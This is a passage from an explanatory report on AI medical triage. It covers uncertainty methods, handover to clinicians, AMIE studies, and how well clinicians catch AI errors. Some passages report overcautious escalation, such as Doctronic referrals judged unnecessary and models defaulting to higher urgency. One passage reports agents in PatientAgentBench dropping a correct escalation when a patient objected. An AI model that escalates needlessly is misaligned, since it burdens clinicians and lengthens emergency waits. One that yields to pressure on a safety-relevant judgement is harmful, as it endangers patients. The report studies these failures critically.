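The guarantee also requires new patients to be *exchangeable* with those set aside, which roughly means that they come from the same population. Eniolade's results show what can happen when they don't. With a target of 90%, the sets contained the right answer for 80% to 98% of the Indian patients but only 21% to 25% of those in Boston. Larger sets would have signalled uncertainty, but four of the five models still gave a single answer for at least 80% of the Boston patients. One of them gave a single answer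 for all 97 and was right about 23, the same number as had kidney disease, so it had probably diagnosed everyone with it. The fifth model gave no answer for about half of the patients, which a system could at least treat as a reason to hand them over to a clinician.

Researchers are working on versions that tolerate such changes. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to set-aside questions that resemble the new one. This method stayed closer to its target than the standard one when the subject changed, but the test used general exam questions rather than patients. Until such methods have worked on patients, a separate check for unusual inputs, like the one described earlier, could flag cases where the guarantee may not apply.

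### Handing over to whoever is likelier to be right

All of these methods assess the model alone, but a handover helps only if the clinician would do better. If a model has a 60% chance of being right about a rash in a photograph and the available doctor has a 50% chance, the model should keep the case. Even a model that is 90% likely to be right about a headache should hand the case over if the doctor is 98% likely to be right.

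Developers can train a system to make this comparison using *learning to defer*, a method Madras, Pitassi and Zemel developed in a 2018 paper. For each past patient, they need the model's answer, a clinician's answer and the true diagnosis. The system learns which kinds of cases the model and the clinician each get wrong, and hands a case over when the expected improvement is worth the clinician's time. Strong and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dvijotham and colleagues as evidence that deferring to clinicians can improve accuracy and efficiency.

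In Bao and colleagues' study, Decision2Care was right in 76% of the cases it would have handed over. In an earlier test on many of the same admissions, four physicians were right in 78% of a random sample, which included easy cases as well as hard ones. On the hard cases alone, they might have done no better than the system. These results show that a system can be good at finding its own likely errors without the handover correcting many of them. Handing over could still help, because doctors at the bedside can examine the patient, which those four could not.

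The main weakness of learning to defer is the data it needs. Few services record a clinician's independent opinion and a confirmed diagnosis for every patient, and hardly any have records of enough rare emergencies to show who recognises them best. The system also learns how particular clinicians perform. If it trained on experienced emergency doctors' decisions and then handed cases to newly qualified doctors, it would overestimate how much they could help. The same would happen if tired staff had to work through a long queue of only difficult cases.

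### Guided deferral

Strong and colleagues tried to make the handover itself more useful. In their *guided deferral*, the model gives the human its prediction along with the best reason for it and the best reason against it. For the pilot study, the system picked the 30 predictions with the lowest confidence, about 5% of a test set drawn from the spinal scan reports. Twenty biomedical researchers, none of them spine specialists, gave their own answers. When they disagreed with the model, they saw its guidance and could change their answers.

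All 20 participants became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. They were also more likely to change their answers when the model was right than when it was wrong. However, they saw guidance only when they disagreed with the model, so it couldn't correct mistakes they shared with the model. They were reading finished reports rather than caring for patients, and the model was small and is now old.

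The way the system picks cases is a more serious problem for triage. It hands over the predictions closest to 50%, using the score

certainty = 2 × |*p* − 0.5|

A 45% chance of a condition scores 0.1 and goes to a human early. A 1% chance scores 0.98, so the system treats it as a safe "no". But if a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, 1% is twice the threshold. Choosing the cases closest to 50% makes sense when both kinds of error are equally bad. For dangerous conditions, developers could keep the guidance and replace the selection rule with one that accounts for how harmful each kind of error is.

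The standard way of scoring deferral can overstate a system's performance when the condition is rare. Researchers remove the least certain cases one at a time, measure accuracy on the rest, and average the results. The best score on the spinal reports was 0.997 out of 1, but a model that answered "no" for every report would have scored about 0.95 while missing every patient with the condition.

### Running the model several times

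If a model gives different answers to the same case, it is probably unsure. A system can therefore run the model several times and hand over when the answers disagree. Bao and colleagues compared this method with their single confidence score, using five runs of another diagnostic agent, MIRA-v2, on the same admissions. They then looked at the 269 cases in which each system was most confident:

| System | Errors among the 269 cases | Cost for all 546 admissions |
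|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care, one run | 4 | $1.31 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B, five runs | 9 | $103 |
| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5, five runs | 5 | $346 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5, five runs | 3 | $399 |

The differences in errors are too small to rank the systems. Repeated runs work about as well as a good confidence score but cost much more, though even the most expensive version costs less than a dollar per patient. Speed may matter more than cost in an emergency, because each MIRA-v2 run took about a minute and a half, while Decision2Care took about two seconds.

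Asking a model the same question repeatedly won't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. ChatGPT Health got one version of the severe asthma case wrong in 15 of 16 responses. A system that measured agreement between responses would have treated the wrong answer as nearly unanimous and told the patient to wait.

### Agreement between two models

A second model might not make the same mistakes as the first. If two models were each wrong in 10% of cases, independently of each other, both would be wrong in only 1%. But the tests described earlier showed that models' mistakes overlap more than they would by chance.

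Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested agreement on 300 real messages that people had sent to an online medical service. In May 2026 they reported results for five pairings of small, inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. If both models chose the same level of urgency, the system accepted it, and otherwise it sent the message to a person. The pairs disagreed on 32% to 43% of messages. When they agreed, how often they were right depended heavily on the answer:

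| Level both models chose | How often it was right |
|---|---|
| Self-care | 91–98% |
| Routine appointment | 54–63% |
| Clinician review within 24 to 48 hours | 24–27% |
| Emergency care | 45–56% |

Agreement between the models was therefore a good sign for self-care but almost useless for urgent review. Even if people had corrected the answers to every message the models disagreed on, the best pair would have scored only 0.71 out of 1 on a measure that weights the four levels equally, because the two models agreed on so many wrong answers.

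Most of the wrong "urgent" answers seem to have been too cautious. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B both chose urgent review for 66 messages and were wrong about 49. At most 16 of those 49 could have been emergencies, so at least 33 needed less urgent care. The prompt included an instruction to choose the higher level when in doubt. These errors would waste clinicians' time but wouldn't leave many patients in danger.

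Wrongly advising self-care is more dangerous, and the results on this are encouraging but limited. None of the four leading models, judged separately, told anyone with an emergency to stay at home or book a routine appointment, but there were only 26 emergencies, so the true rate could still be as high as about 11%. The researchers also picked out likely emergencies partly by searching for alarming keywords, which would tend to miss people with atypical symptoms. No clinician set the correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed them, and the two researchers changed 38%. Some of the models' apparent errors, especially between neighbouring levels, may be cases on which doctors would also disagree.

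Zhou and Li suggest that a service could accept self-care answers when both models agree, with regular audits, and have people review anything urgent. This would save clinicians' time on the easiest messages. But if both models gave a self-care answer to a patient whose heart attack felt like indigestion, nobody would look at the case unless it was in an audit.

### Following up the cases a system keeps

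Clinicians never see the cases a system doesn't hand over, so a service that reviews only its referrals can't tell how many emergencies the system has missed. The service also has to follow up a sample of the other cases, for instance by checking hospital records two weeks later.

Showing that a system rarely misses emergencies among the patients it does not hand over takes a large sample. If researchers follow *n* of these patients and find no missed emergency, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing a rate below 0.5% would take about 600 patients without a miss, and a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000. Decision2Care kept 269 cases, too few to show a rate below 1.1% even if it had made no errors.

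Researchers also learn little from an average about the patients who are hardest to assess. If 1 in 20 of the patients the system doesn't hand over is an older person with vague symptoms, researchers would need to follow about 12,000 patients to have 600 in that group. They could follow fewer by sampling a larger share of these older patients, if the system had recorded enough to identify them.

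## How a case should be passed to a clinician

Handing a case over protects the patient only if a clinician acts on it. *Mark Simpson* (Wilson, 2026), an English coroner's report, describes a 59-year-old man who rang NHS 111, the health service's urgent advice line, in September 2025 after about seven hours of chest pain. The service told him to call an ambulance if the pain became dramatically worse or he felt breathless, and it sent a detailed summary to his GP practice. A staff member with no medical qualification dealt with the summary. No GP saw it and nobody added it to his record, so the call was missing from the record when the practice had an abnormal ECG to review ten days later. He died of heart disease in October, still waiting for a cardiology appointment that his GP had marked as urgent in May but the hospital had treated as routine.

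No AI was involved, but an AI triage tool that sent its summaries to the same practice would depend on the same staff. To follow a handover from the start, suppose the 41-year-old woman with the headache uses a tool that does ask the right question and answers that the pain peaked within seconds.

### Stopping the conversation

Once a patient's answer shows that it isn't safe for her to stay at home, the tool should stop taking her medical history, because nothing more she says about it would change that. The tool should ask only about things that affect the next few minutes, such as whether she is alone or has become drowsy. If a case is only just above the threshold for handing over to a clinician, there may be time for another question that could settle whether to do so.

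The typical failure at this point is that the tool backs down. The woman might reply that she often gets headaches and doesn't want to waste anyone's time. In *PatientAgentBench*, the weakest AI agents sometimes dropped a correct escalation when the patient objected. Developers could prevent this by having the tool lower the urgency only if the patient corrects a fact, for example by explaining that she misread the question and the pain built up over an hour.

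### What to tell the patient

The tool should tell the patient where to go, how soon and why, in a message she can take in while in pain. It could say that a headache that peaks within seconds can mean bleeding around the brain, and that she should go to an emergency department now and not drive herself. It shouldn't say that she has a bleed, because most people who report such a headache don't have one.

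Many people who get such advice don't follow it. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* compares two AI triage tools, a chatbot and an older questionnaire. Among users who answered a survey afterwards, only 23.7% of those the chatbot advised to go to an emergency department intended to go, compared with 10.5% for the questionnaire. For advice to call an ambulance, the figures were 11.5% and 4.9%. Only 31% of chatbot users and 6% of questionnaire users answered the survey, so the true figures could be quite different.

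Telephone services report that patients follow their advice more often. *Evaluation of the performance of telephone triage service* reports that about half of the patients sent to an emergency department went. In *Regional Virtual Acute Care Helpline in Singapore*, 77% of 397 callers arrived within 72 hours. Among families who gave feedback to a Swiss children's service, 84% followed its advice, according to *Ease pediatric emergency department crowding in Switzerland with high-quality telephone triage*. Talking to a person may make the advice more persuasive, but people who phone may also already be more worried, and parents may take fewer risks with a child.

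A tool could at least ask the woman whether she is going to hospital and, if not, what is stopping her. If she has no transport, it can tell her to call an ambulance. If she thinks the pain will pass, it can explain that a bleed can still be dangerous even if the pain eases.

### Who receives the case, and how soon

The emergency department will see the woman if she goes. A less urgent case usually goes as a message to a GP practice or the service's own clinicians, and someone qualified has to be responsible for reading it. Heerschap and colleagues list unclear points of clinician oversight among the risks that developers of triage tools should measure.

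*Allan Hamilton* (Mutch, 2024), another coroner's report, describes a man who emailed his GP practice about breathing difficulties on 14 November 2023. The practice replied three days later to ask if he still needed an appointment. By 19 November he had died of pneumonia. Mutch concluded that he would probably not have died that day if a doctor had seen him on the 14th, and criticised the practice for having no system to track emails. The practice denied encouraging patients to use email (The Pike Practice, *SSP Response to Regulation 28*, 2024). Even so, the man had no way of knowing that his message was waiting unread. An automatic reply could have told him when someone would read it and what to do in the meantime.

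Each level of urgency also needs a time limit. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an AI agent that sorts readings from blood pressure cuffs, oxygen sensors and scales in patients' homes, using guidelines that set a response time for each level of severity. But clinicians can't keep to time limits if cases arrive faster than they can review them. Suppose 30 cases arrive each hour and the clinicians can review 20. After two hours, 20 cases are waiting, and a new case at the back of the queue will wait an hour.

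A service has to monitor the queue and send patients elsewhere before their wait exceeds the time limit. If nobody opens an urgent message, the system should alert a second clinician, and then someone should phone the patient.

### What the summary should contain

England's health safety investigator found that online consultation tools did not always let GP practices collect the information they needed for decisions about care (HSSIB's *Patient and staff concerns over GP online consultation tools* (2024)). An AI system can collect more, but the clinician also needs to know what is missing. A summary for the woman might contain the following:

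| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Action needed | Emergency assessment now |
| Findings | Headache since 6pm yesterday; peaked within seconds while lifting a suitcase; worst of her life |
| Symptoms she said she doesn't have | Fever, weakness in an arm or leg |
| Not asked | Neck stiffness, blood-thinning medicines, family history of brain bleeds |
| Dangerous conditions not excluded | Bleeding around the brain, torn artery in the neck |
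| Reasons for doubt | Very short answers; no examination |
| Advice given, and her response | Go to an emergency department now; she says her husband will drive her |

The summary should distinguish symptoms she doesn't have from symptoms she wasn't asked about. If it leaves out neck stiffness, a busy doctor may assume her neck is fine, the same mistake models make with missing facts. The exact start time also matters, because it affects whether a lumbar puncture would be useful.

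A common failure is to mention the most dangerous possibility too late in the summary. If a brain bleed appears fourth in a list of possible diagnoses, after a long account of the patient's history, a doctor with two minutes to spare may not reach it.

### Confirming that the patient was seen

A delivery receipt shows only that a message arrived, so the service also needs to record when a clinician opened it, when the patient was seen and what the clinician found. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* covers a service in which emergency physicians double-checked a nurse phone line's advice. The researchers recorded whether patients told to go to an emergency department arrived within 4, 24 and 72 hours. For a possible brain bleed, only the 4-hour check would be soon enough to be much use.

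In the Singapore study, 92 of the 397 callers sent to an emergency department didn't arrive within three days. Some may have felt better or gone to another hospital, but others may have become too ill to travel. A service could find out what happened by phoning them.

A service can also lose track of patients when it sends them somewhere less urgent. *Use of artificial intelligence for reverse referral* tested Mediktor, an AI tool, on low-urgency patients at a hospital emergency department. It advised some to go to an urgent care centre and others to stay, but 79% of those it told to stay chose the centre anyway. Of all the participants, 26% got care at neither place. Most of them probably came to no harm, but a service that assumed they had reached the centre would not know if any had been harmed.

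A general-purpose chatbot usually has no clinician to send the case to, so the patient has to pass on the information. The chatbot could write a few lines for the patient to show at reception. It could also send a message half an hour later to check that the patient has left to get care.

### Guardrailed AMIE

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, July 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE that takes the patient's history and then hands the case to a physician, who is responsible for any individual advice. The system used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model.

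The system starts with general questions, lists possible diagnoses, and asks further questions to tell them apart. It then summarises the history so the patient can correct it, and explains that a physician will review the conversation. A second AI agent checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or a personal recommendation. After the conversation, the system writes a medical note and drafts a message to the patient. The physician sees both beside the full transcript, edits them if needed, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

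The physician can do this at any time, so live supervision is not needed. Vedadi and colleagues contrast this arrangement with a chatbot run by the telehealth company Alan, where a GP must rate every reply within 15 minutes.

To test the system, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. They acted out each scenario with AMIE, with a primary care physician who had little experience of independent practice, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note and a draft message. More experienced physicians reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

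| Measure | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Listed red-flag symptoms covered | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Reviewer saw no clinically significant reason to edit the message | 55% | 45% | 58% |
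| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation. The time for a text consultation comes from an earlier study, and the saving over an ordinary appointment could be much smaller because typing to a patient is slower than talking. AMIE's notes were also longer than the clinicians' and took slightly longer to review.

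Reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit half of AMIE's treatment and testing plans. Common edits included adding an important test, raising the level of care and shortening the text. One note failed to mention that the patient might need to go into hospital. Another left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then gave its absence as a reason to doubt gallbladder inflammation. False or misremembered details appeared in 12.5% of AMIE's notes, a rate similar to that of the human groups.

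Editing improved the list of diagnoses in about 7% of AMIE's cases and made it worse in 22%. Some reviewers said in interviews that the software gave them too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly.

AMIE's results are impressive, but the comparison put the clinicians at a disadvantage. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, warn that the process suited an AI system and probably underestimates what clinicians can do. None of the clinicians had trained for it, and physicians aren't used to withholding advice. The scenarios do not represent ordinary practice, and actors are not real patients. Only one person judged whether each conversation contained individual advice, though raters had often disagreed about this before. Reviewers also found the work mentally tiring. Vedadi and colleagues point out that even a very good clinician wouldn't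 ask about all the red flags.

The ban on advice could itself be dangerous because it covers recommendations for tests and referrals. Read literally, it would stop the system from telling the woman with the headache to go to hospital now. A real service would need an exception that let the system give emergency advice without waiting for the reviewer.

### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. One hundred patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did suggest possible diagnoses, which it presented as topics to discuss with the doctor. The doctor was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before the visit.

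Patients had to be adults who already used the clinic, spoke English as their main language, and had an account on its website. They also needed a computer, because the supervision didn't work on a phone. They could have only one main complaint, and triage staff must already have decided that they didn't need emergency care. The study excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints. Even so, two people turned out to be ineligible during the chat, because they wanted to discuss something other than the recorded reason for their appointment.

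A physician watched every conversation live and had to stop it if anyone seemed at risk of harming themselves or others, if the AI caused significant distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. None of the 100 conversations met these criteria, but with a sample this small, the true rate among similar patients could still be as high as about 3%.

Supervisors stepped in with comments in three cases. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's description of a past operation as upcoming. The first two comments concerned urgency, which an unsupervised system would have to assess alone.

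Eight weeks after the appointments, doctors reviewed the records of the 98 patients who attended to check AMIE's diagnoses. AMIE's first suggestion was right in 56% of cases, its first three included the right diagnosis in 75%, and its full list of up to seven included it in 90%. In about half of the cases, however, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis. AMIE's confidence rose during the conversations but didn't predict whether its diagnosis was right, so the doctor could not have used a confidence score in the summary to tell which cases to doubt.

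Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses and the safety of its plans about as highly as those of the clinic's staff. They rated the staff's plans as more practical and better value. The staff had some advantages, since they could examine the patient, read the medical record and use AMIE's summary.

In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians reported having no chance to read the summary or the transcript before the visit. The system wasn't connected to the clinic's records, so research staff had to email the documents. This did little harm because every patient already had an appointment. In a service where a clinician must read the summary before the patient can get an appointment, the same failure rate would leave more than a quarter of patients waiting.

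The study shows that AMIE can work in a busy clinic with a physician watching, but this arrangement takes more physician time than it saves. In February 2026 Google announced a nationwide randomised study with the telemedicine provider Included Health, according to the American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026).

### Services that have published their rates

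Included Health had already tested a different assistant, built on GPT-4, with half of its patients between June and August 2025. The assistant sorted questions into standard, high-risk and emergency, and clinicians reviewed all of its clinical conversations every day for seven weeks. Included Health's *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance* reports that the assistant classified and routed 80% of questions appropriately. It failed to trigger its safeguard in 1.7% of high-risk cases, although the company says its answers still directed those patients to suitable care. 65% fewer standard-risk questions went straight to staff.

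Doctronic has published more detail about its prescription renewals in Utah. Its contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), requires monthly reports on how many requests the AI accepts and denies and how often physicians agree. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results for the first five months. Applied to 1,000 requests, its percentages would give roughly these numbers:

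| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | At least one of up to two reviewers agreed | 698 |
| Renew | Neither reviewer agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

The physicians judged nearly a third of the escalations unnecessary. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could adjust the system to approve more requests. That would save physicians' time, but it might also add to the 22 renewals that neither reviewer supported, so Doctronic should report the numbers of unnecessary escalations and unsupported renewals after any change.

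The sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed it, although the state has started an independent review. The results are also for renewals, so they provide little evidence about new symptoms.

An escalation rate is hard to interpret without knowing who uses the service. The Singapore helpline referred about 14% of its calls to an emergency department, while the telephone service that reported that half of its patients followed its advice referred 42% of the patients it triaged. The second service may have been too cautious, or its callers may have been more seriously ill.

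### Too much escalation

Unnecessary referrals can greatly increase waiting times in an emergency department that is already nearly full. In the simplest model of a queue, where patients arrive at random and staff treat them one at a time,

average hours in the department = 1 ÷ (patients it can treat per hour − patients arriving per hour)

In a simple queueing model, if a department can treat 10 patients an hour and 9 arrive, the average visit lasts an hour. If a cautious chatbot raises arrivals to 9.5, the average visit lasts two hours. Real departments treat several people at once and see the sickest first, so most of the extra waiting falls on patients who seem less urgent, some of whom will have atypical heart attacks or infections.

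It is hard to tell which referrals were unnecessary. In the Singapore study, 148 of the callers sent to an emergency department were admitted to hospital and 157 went home after assessment. The study counts the second group as over-triage. But if the woman with the sudden headache had a normal scan and went home, sending her would still have been right, because nobody could have excluded a bleed without the scan. It would be fairer to judge a referral by whether a clinician with only the information available at the time would have sent the patient.

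Good triage can reduce total emergency visits even though it sends in some people who had not planned to go. Among the Swiss families who gave feedback, 52% of those planning an emergency visit followed advice not to go, while 18% of those not planning one followed advice to go. That is roughly 190 visits avoided and 30 added.

Developers can also tell a system what doesn't justify escalation. The home-monitoring agent in *From Days to Minutes* isn't allowed to escalate a case just because the patient hasn't seen a clinician recently, has a long-standing uncontrolled illness or has many conditions. It needs some evidence that the patient has become unstable. This should prevent many false alarms in people with chronic disease, but it could delay help for someone whose condition is getting worse without a clear change in the readings.

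A clinician can also assess patients remotely before they are seen in the emergency department. *The effectiveness of the diversion of patients from an emergency department* covers 339 patients from a hospital's waiting room who had a virtual consultation instead of an in-person one. The clinicians diverted 258 of them from the physical department, and 30 of those returned within a week. None had died three months later. The hospital offered this only to patients it had put in its two least urgent categories, and a virtual consultation wouldn't help someone who needs an immediate scan.

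## Whether clinicians catch the AI's mistakes, and what happens when review is reduced

A prompt, clear handover doesn't protect the patient if the clinician doesn't notice that the AI is wrong. The AMA's case for physician approval depends on doctors usually noticing. Research on aviation gave an early reason to doubt this, because it found that people working with automated systems tend to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. This tendency is called *automation bias*, and researchers have since tested doctors for it by deliberately showing them bad advice.

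### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

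Physicians in the group with flawed suggestions put the right diagnosis first 76.1% of the time, versus 90.5% in the other group. After adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points. On a broader score that also covered reasoning and next steps, it was 14.0 points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the drop in those cases was about twice as large, roughly 37 points for the leading diagnosis. The training didn't prevent automation bias, but every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

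Experience gives clinicians some protection against the AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

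| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, good suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that residents with more training had about a tenth of the odds of automation bias. The size of that effect is very uncertain because there were so few participants.

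Clinicians may feel just as sure when the AI misleads them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, they were right 62.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence didn't vary with the AI's accuracy. Some of the gap in their accuracy may be because cases that mislead an AI are also harder for people.

### Whether citations help

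Showing the AI's sources should make its mistakes easier to find. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers, with citations, and could change their own. CORA is a system built on the open model Llama 4 Scout. The physicians also rated whether each source supported CORA's answer.

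Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their own mistakes and abandoned 23 correct answers. Whether they made the right choice when they disagreed with CORA depended heavily on the citations:

| Disagreement | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
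| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row contains only 48 decisions. The physicians also rated the citations after reading CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The study therefore doesn't prove that the citations caused the mistakes, though it shows that a doctor can look at the source, as a careful reviewer should, and still abandon a correct answer.

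Explanations may not solve the problem either. *AI Consilium (2026)* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't remove the effect.

### Where reviewers did better

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation (2026)* reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in only 12 of those did pathologists adopt its error and make a worse diagnosis as a result. The pathologists were specialists doing a narrow task, and the evidence was in the sample they were examining.

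*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the notes would also look alike if doctors had mostly ignored the chatbot, and comparing overall patterns could easily miss a few dangerous errors.

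Reviewers can miss an AI's mistakes even when they can see the evidence, as the mammogram readers did, but they have little chance of catching them when they can't. A GP who approves a chatbot's summary of a headache sees only what the chatbot recorded. If the chatbot never asked whether the pain peaked within seconds, the headache may look like migraine to the GP as well.

### Whether a doctor improves on the AI

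*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with OpenAI's o1, now an old model. *Science* published the study on 30 April 2026, according to Smithsonian magazine. In the preprint, the model and two senior physicians listed possible diagnoses for 79 patients from a Boston emergency department, using the written records available at three points. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The table gives the share of lists with the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

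| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The published figures are similar, at 67% for the model and 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

A separate experiment in the preprint tested how many must-not-miss diagnoses an earlier version of the model, o1-preview, listed in 18 teaching cases. It listed a median of 92% of them per case from the triage information alone, not significantly more than senior physicians, trainees or GPT-4. Sivanathan and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can be better at diagnosis without being safer. They may be right, but an experiment with 18 cases and a score near the maximum was unlikely to detect an advantage. It also doesn't show how many must-not-miss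 diagnoses o1 listed for the emergency patients.

When a model beats doctors working alone, most of the evidence suggests that doctors using the model do no better than the model by itself. On six difficult cases that Brodeur and colleagues took from an earlier trial, the median score was 92% for GPT-4 alone, 76% for physicians using it and 74% for physicians without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, physicians did better with AI than with ordinary references, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but they didn't outperform the AI alone. The figures from Chanda and colleagues imply that CORA was right on about 87% of the questions that three physicians rated, compared with the 82.6% that physicians reached with its help.

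Whether review reduces errors depends on how good the AI already is. Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of an AI's wrong answers and makes 3% of its right answers wrong. If the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 40 answers and makes 27 wrong. If a better AI is wrong in only 50, the same reviewer corrects 20 and makes about 29 wrong, so patients as a group would get more correct answers without the review.

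The JAMA article by Emanuel, Khosla and others makes this argument, and Medical Economics reports that it draws on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments with people and AI. Similarly, physicians' edits in the guardrailed AMIE study made the list of diagnoses worse about three times as often as they improved it.

The formula, however, weights all errors equally. If one of the 20 corrections catches a missed brain bleed and the 29 spoiled answers lead only to needless blood tests, the review is well worth having. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know which mistakes clinicians catch, but experiments with a few dozen physicians and a handful of cases include too few missed emergencies to show this.

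### The evidence from Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most of the clinicians are clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, reverses the usual order of review by having the AI check the clinician's notes in the background. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one comes with optional advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must read it before continuing but can still reject it.

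Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without access to a decision-support tool that ran on GPT-4o, across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians who rated the records found that clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

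These are large benefits for a cheap tool, but the raters judged written records, and care can look better than it was when a tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance. The researchers, several of whom worked for Penda or OpenAI, found no safety report in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

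Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) looked for bad advice directly. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics. The records were from July to September 2024, before Penda introduced the version with coloured alerts. The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of encounters, but the panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, the 7.8% mentioned earlier. Sivanathan and colleagues report that clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those cases.

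Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all encounters, so they seem to have accepted harmful advice more readily than advice in general. This comparison is rough because the model may often have had nothing useful to add. The tool fully removed a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 encounters, while 67 harmful recommendations reached the final notes. By simple count it did more good than harm, but the count doesn't show which group of errors was more serious.

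Korom and colleagues report that Penda's own quality team had found no unsafe advice from the first version in 100 randomly chosen cases. If 7.8% of encounters had contained harmful advice, a random sample of 100 would have missed all of it only about once in 3,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for what counted as harmful, or the advice changed between the reviews. A company that reports a clean audit should say who judged the cases and how.

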